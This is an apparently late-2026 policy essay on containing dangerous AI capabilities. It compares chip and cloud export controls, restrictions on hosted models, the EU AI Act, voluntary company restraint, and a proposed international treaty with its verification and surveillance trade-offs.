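Suppose taking part is worth $100 million to a company and complying costs $20 million. Cheating avoids that $20 million and brings in another $30 million after its other costs. If the regulator catches half of the cheats and wrongly punishes 2% of honest companies, any penalty between about $104 million and $4 billion deters cheating without driving honest companies away. If it catches only 7% of cheats and wrongly punishes 5% of honest companies, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 billion to deter cheating, but anything above $1.6 billion drives honest companies away. No penalty can then do both, so the regulator has to improve detection before larger fines can help.

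Companies can also change what they sell after an inspection. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models a firm that responds to a sanction by redesigning its product, so the regulator has to detect the violation again. For example, a provider might stop its model writing one type of exploit but leave a similar type available. Better monitoring with AI can end this cycle, but only if the regulator invests beyond a certain threshold. Below it, more monitoring may only create more work, so a small regulator with a few AI tools could be busier but change very little.

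### What governments have tried

The main instruments differ in what they cover and in how much of the work of enforcement falls on governments.

| Instrument | Coverage | Enforcement | Main costs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Advanced chips sold abroad, and equipment for making them | Export licences and action against smuggling | Lost sales, dearer computing for foreign developers | In force; Washington has approved limited H200 chip sales to China |
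| Cloud customer checks | Rented computing | Cloud companies check customers | Paperwork and less privacy | The US has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips abroad |
| Model export controls | Foreigners' use of named models | Orders to the developer | Lost service and trust | Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted in June |
| EU rules | General-purpose models on the EU market | European Commission | Testing, documents and reporting | Enforcement powers since 2 August |
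| Voluntary promises | Companies that choose to join | Mostly reputation | Borne by those that comply | Widely used |
| Treaty halting dangerous development | Large training runs and some research, worldwide | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions | Lost progress, secrecy and freedom to do research | Proposal |

### Chips and cloud computing

Chip controls mainly make it more expensive for a foreign company to train a model near the frontier. If the controls worked, open-weight models would fall further behind the frontier.

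Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the controls have failed, because three years of tightening restrictions did not put China at a lasting disadvantage and the gap narrowed. In late 2024, Chinese open-weight models received under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In 2026, they accounted for about 61% of usage among its top models.

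This is good evidence that people like cheap Chinese models, but we can't learn much from it about what the controls achieved. Usage depends on price as well as ability, and customers who buy directly from OpenAI don't appear in OpenRouter's figures. The gap might also have narrowed faster without the controls, but nobody can compare Chinese progress with and without them. The controls clearly haven't kept dangerous hacking skills out of Chinese models for long.

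Checks on cloud customers cover people who rent chips instead of buying them. Large training jobs are fairly easy to find because they cost a lot and few companies own enough chips to run one, so enforcement costs should grow slowly. But a check sensitive enough to detect someone restoring a filtered skill to an open-weight model would also flag students' homework. Cloud checks are therefore much better suited to delaying a rival's frontier model than to stopping a criminal from altering an existing one.

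### Controls on the models themselves

The United States had planned to control model weights before it restricted Claude. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, explains that the planned rule let developers publish open-weight models without a licence. This exemption left a large gap in containment, because anyone could download those weights. The Commerce Department said that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. A ban on publishing would also have faced a serious challenge in court, because American courts treat computer code as protected speech. In May 2025 the department began withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

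The June 2026 order against Anthropic controlled who could use a hosted model. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) argues that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than those on physical goods. Unlike a shipment of chips, an app doesn't pass through customs, where officers could inspect it.

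In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) says the quick reversal of the export control showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain while other companies offer similar skills. This is plausible, but the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, so it may simply have got what it wanted.

Competitors used the opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and a Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the order. But a model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day to train, so the order can have affected at most the timing and advertising of its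 release.

A less drastic approach would be to give different countries different versions of a hosted model, which Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* calls capability tiering. This resembles Daybreak, except that access would depend on the country instead of the customer. Providers could keep monitoring foreign users and withdraw a skill without withdrawing the whole model. But a user's country is a poor guide to their intent. A criminal in an approved country could still apply for access that a hospital in an excluded country would lose. The US government would also have only indirect control, because the providers are private companies that depend on foreign customers for growth.

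### Laws and voluntary promises

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. Only the European Commission enforces these rules, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. Under the Commission's guidelines, a serious cybersecurity breach of a model or its physical infrastructure counts as an incident, so a company whose weights were stolen would probably have to report it. The guidelines aren't binding, and neither is the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and other developers have signed to help show that they comply with the Act.

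The Act is more likely to help regulators learn about a dangerous skill than to prevent its spread. For example, a report of stolen weights helps defenders but doesn't recover the weights. The Act may cost less than critics suggest. RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* attributes the often-cited burden on European companies mostly to data protection law, industry-specific rules and national policies rather than to the AI Act.

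The EU can't expect other countries to copy its rules. *AI regulation*, a paper on competition between jurisdictions, argues that too much is at stake for them to let the EU or the United States set the terms. It predicts fragmented rules with occasional cooperation. Fragmentation is bad for containment because one permissive jurisdiction is enough to make a skill available for download.

Companies in China must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public, and over 700 models had cleared both steps by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They conclude that China's example undermines the American excuse that regulation would hand Beijing the lead. They are right that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry. But the reviews did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, which helped testers with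 exploits without refusing. A review that is strict about political content doesn't help contain dangerous skills unless it also checks for hacking ability.

American federal policy is less binding. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of models' cyber skills before release. California has a frontier-safety law in force, and New York's takes effect in 2027. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed mandatory testing in June, with a government power to block unsafe releases. The proposal is sensible because it directly addresses the undercutting problem, though a company that already pays for careful testing has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay too.

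Until such rules exist, much depends on what companies choose to do. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering to Them*, gives the example of Anthropic's search for a chemical weapons specialist, who would do work much like an international inspector's but answer to the company. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and its own inspectors, but it can't require an AI company to hand over its test results. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise has no mandate to monitor AI models that could help nonstate actors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*.

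Sofi predicts that companies' voluntary arrangements won't survive competition without outside oversight. So far they have held up better than Sofi predicts. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their strongest hacking models, and Z.ai at first held back GLM-5.3. But each of these companies had some lead to protect or a reputation to build, so their restraint is weak evidence about what a struggling company would do if its main selling point were a model that refused less.

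### A treaty to stop dangerous development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a far stricter solution in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sees a serious threat to human survival in AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their proposed treaty is mainly meant to stop anyone from building such AI before people know how to make it safe, but it would also slow the appearance of new dangerous skills.

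They argue that one country can't do this alone. If the United States paused, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined, the next country would probably need a couple of years. The treaty would therefore start with the United States and China and then draw in everyone else, through shared benefits or, if necessary, sanctions. It would work like this:

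1. **Limit training.** The treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
2. **Find the chips.** Governments trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants, and track new ones from the factory.
3. **Watch how people use them.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors check that the chips there run existing models and don't train forbidden ones.
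4. **Restrict research.** The treaty bans work on more capable general AI and on anything that would make the limits harder to verify. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars may continue.
5. **Respond to violations.** Countries begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and may go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

The training limit is strict even by 2025 standards. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, five times the limit. Research is restricted too, because better methods would otherwise make the limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the calculations needed for a given level of skill fall to a third each year. At that rate, someone could train a model like gpt-oss-120b within the limit after about a year and a half, and with no monitoring at all after less than six years. A single good idea can speed this up. The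 transformer, the design behind current language models, provided about two years' worth of these savings.

Finding hidden chips would be the hardest part of enforcement as thresholds fall. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce such agreements, finds that this task is the most likely to become unmanageable. Better chips fit the same computing power into smaller buildings, and new techniques let developers spread training across distant machines. The study also does not settle who would run the inspections or what would justify a response.

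A more basic limitation is that the treaty would be much better at preventing new dangerous skills than at containing those of an AGI already on sale. It lets people keep using existing models, so GPT-6 Astra would keep its hacking skills and everyone would keep their copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Scher and colleagues, who proposed the treaty, accept that once a model can cause catastrophic harm simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, and that this requires more invasive measures.

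They also accept that there is no political will for the treaty yet, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency. They think the treaty would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it when it was written, but that delay makes it harder to enforce.

### Could rivals trust each other?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects that an agreement would bind the United States more than China (NIPP, 2026). It argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements but uses its power to avoid the obligations, while the United States enforces treaties as law. This objection is strong against an agreement based on promises but weaker against one based on inspections, and Scher and colleagues already assume that each side will suspect the other of hiding chips.

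But inspections reveal secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the failure of talks on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, partly because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each visit would have reassured the inspecting country but also given it a chance to spy. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement could have the same problem if inspectors needed to see training methods worth billions of dollars.

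The article considers a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would tell each other about large training runs and accept some monitoring, without limiting what either could build. This could give defenders earlier warning of a dangerous skill, though it would not prevent the skill from appearing. The agreement is likely to appeal to a country that expects its lead to be short, but much less to one that thinks a small lead could become permanent.

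RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) uses game theory to study when rivals could keep to an agreement. It concludes that a government must be able to see what its own AI industry is doing before it can prove its compliance to a rival. Registers of large computing facilities and mandatory incident reports are therefore useful preparation, even if no treaty follows. In the model, verification also becomes less effective as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish cheating. If leaders believe the claim by OpenAI's president that the AGI era has begun, they may think it is already too late for verification to work.

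### Surveillance, power and trade

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a strategy of tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into AI systems. Toner thinks such strict nonproliferation would damage freedom, because the controls have to cover more and more people as costs fall.

Scher and colleagues share some of this concern. They consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable and would restrict research partly to avoid it. But thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could then face surveillance instead, through interviews and intelligence gathering. They reply that governments already restrict nuclear research and inspect nuclear plants, and that narrow legal powers and multilateral oversight could limit abuse.

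Their stronger reply is that superintelligence without a treaty could give one to ten people unprecedented power. This is a good reason to accept some loss of freedom if superintelligence is close, but it doesn't justify the same powers for stopping criminals from writing exploits, which software makers can partly counter by patching their software.

Licensing can also concentrate power. If only three companies can afford to comply, a government may find them too important to punish. CNAS warns that a dominant provider could become too big to fail, but also that dangerous skills are harder to control in a market with many providers. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a policy be judged partly by whether it disadvantages cautious companies and countries, and whether someone could misuse it to concentrate power. A rule that applied only to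 models with a proven dangerous skill would do better on both tests than a licence for all AI development, because a start-up with a harmless model would not have to comply.

Controls also drive some customers away from the country that imposes them. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the Fable suspension showed foreign governments and businesses that their access to American AI could be cut off overnight. Singapore's national model already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model. They also say that up to 70% of technical staff at American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of the laboratories' own engineers. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born people are American citizens, but the order did cut off some of Anthropic's staff.

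Losing foreign customers hurts containment as well as profits, because the provider can no longer monitor how a company uses AI once it moves from Claude to a downloaded model. A short, narrow restriction with clear rules should drive away fewer customers than a sudden order covering every foreigner.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also think chip controls may have forced China to build a cheaper AI industry of its own. When the United States allowed some sales of the H200, the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the chip, although it was better than the domestic alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China isn't putting a race to AGI above everything else. It may equally show that China now values independence from American suppliers more than improving its models quickly. If so, the United States has given up future leverage in exchange for a delay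 now. Defenders of the controls can reply that China might have sought independence anyway, and that a delay is valuable if someone uses the time. Koonin argues in a paper on AI regulation that no single jurisdiction can limit which capabilities exist. A country can still regulate how people on its territory use them, and it can require companies under its jurisdiction to give software makers and hospitals a head start.
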